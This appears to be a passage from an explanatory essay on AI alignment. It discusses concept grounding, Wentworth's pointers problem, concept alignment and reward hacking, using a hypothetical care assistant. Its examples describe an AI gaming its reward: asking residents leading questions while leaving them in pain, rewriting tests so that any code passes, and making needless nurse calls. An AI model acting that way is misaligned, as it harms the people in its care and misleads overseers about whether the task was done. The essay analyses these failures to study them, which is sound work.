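Asking leading questions raises the score more than relieving five people's pain does. It also reduces the reward for relieving pain afterwards, because each resident whose pain ends adds only 1 − q reports to the score. That gain is 0.7 at first but 0.1 once q reaches 0.9. If relieving pain takes any effort, the assistant will score highest by asking leading questions and leaving people in pain.

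The assistant in this example need not misunderstand pain, and it might need to understand it very well to know which residents would agree with a leading question and when to ask. On the theories of reference discussed earlier, its word "pain" could refer to pain through the people who wrote about it, but its goal would still concern reports of pain.

John Wentworth describes the general difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People want certain things to be true of the world, not just estimated to be true. Wentworth imagines an AI that learns what someone wants by having them rank pictures of possible worlds. The person ranks worlds low if the news shows mass graves, but cannot spot a massacre that the pictures leave out. The AI may then learn that the person prefers massacres to stay out of the news.

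Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures doesn't solve this, because people cannot foresee everything an action will cause. Some actions may not fit their understanding of the world at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted a medieval scholar's. Watching what people do isn't enough either, because someone can care about the happiness of a stranger their choices will never affect, and nothing in their behaviour will reveal that they care.

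Better sensors would make it harder to satisfy the care assistant's goal with words alone. The home could monitor heart rates and film faces, but a sedative might slow the heart and relax the face of someone who is still in pain. Wentworth points out that people's values depend on what is going on inside things that look the same from outside, and that a smile may really be a grimace. A robot with every human sense would have this problem too, since nobody can directly perceive another person's pain. Grounding a model in sight and touch may improve its estimates, but a goal defined by those estimates would still not be about the residents themselves.

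A model may also divide up the world differently from people. *The Pointers Problem Distilled* gives the example of depression, a concept that people use to group symptoms and predict what will help. An AI might predict the same symptoms without any single state that corresponds to depression. Developers who wanted the AI to reduce depression would then have to find out what in its picture of the world matches that concept. Some concepts may not match anything in the world either. Wentworth asks, for example, what an AI should do for someone who wants ghosts to be happy.

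Differences in concepts can also mislead a system that infers what people want. Suppose a resident lies flat every night because she doesn't know that her bed can be raised. A system that assumes she does know will infer that she likes lying flat, and another month of observations will only strengthen that inference. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) analyses such mistakes mathematically. It proposes inferring a person's concepts and values together, and in its experiments people did much the same when interpreting someone else's actions.

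### Does knowing a concept make a model act on it?

A capable model will probably understand what people mean by "comfortable", but fixing the care assistant also requires training it to act on that understanding.

Suppose developers train a model to write programs and reward it whenever a program passes automatic tests. The model could write a program that works, or it could rewrite the tests so that any program passes. Both earn the full reward, and rewriting the tests may be easier. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for getting a high score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task properly.

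The model might rewrite the tests because it wrongly classifies doing so as allowed. That would be a mistake in applying the concept of cheating, and a clearer rule could correct it. But the model could also rewrite the tests while correctly classifying this as cheating. The reward doesn't depend on that classification, so training could make the cheating more frequent without changing the model's concept of it. A better definition of cheating would not help then, and the developers would have to detect when the model rewrites tests and stop rewarding it for doing so.

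Training can also teach a model to value a means to what people want as an end in itself. Judges may approve when the care assistant calls a nurse, because a nurse usually relieves pain. Suppose the assistant learns to value each call at 0.1 and each case of relief at 1. It would then value eleven unnecessary calls more than relieving one person's pain. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even slightly confusing means with ends can cause severe misalignment in a simple constructed case. According to the paper, future systems might separate the two better, but probably not perfectly.

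There are two views of what should worry developers most. One is that the concepts have to come first. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that people and AI systems need to share concepts before anyone can try to align their values. It does not argue that this requires a body, but someone who agrees with Harnad could add that a concept learned only from words is likely to fail in situations that text doesn't describe. The accident clips support this. A well-meaning assistant cannot respond to pain that it doesn't notice, and human judges cannot correct it if they don't notice the pain either.

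On the other view, motivation is the harder problem. Models already contain a lot of knowledge about harm and consent, and each generation contains more, but training can still reward the wrong behaviour. More knowledge could even make the problem worse, since the care assistant needs to understand people to mislead them. In a simpler example, one of the robot policies that Xie and Alanwar tested could follow instructions but ignored them in scenes where it had not needed them during training.

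The second view is more convincing for consent, honesty and human control. Text explains the rules for these in detail, and a missing sensation is probably not why a model breaks them. The model may still lack current information, such as whether a resident has changed her mind, but a message or a working sensor can supply that. The worry about concepts is more serious for pain and for injuries that nobody has described. Danziger's patients had bodies and had spent their lives among people who feel pain, but they still underestimated the pain in the accident clips.

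Their results also suggest that motivation can partly make up for a missing sensation. The more empathic patients gave higher ratings to pain they had never felt, though a correlation among 12 people is weak evidence, and empathy is not the same as wanting to help. An assistant that is uncertain how much a fall hurts can ask the resident and call a nurse. Asking helps only if the assistant is trying to find out the answer. An assistant rewarded for reports of comfort has an incentive to steer the resident toward giving one, which makes the answer worthless.
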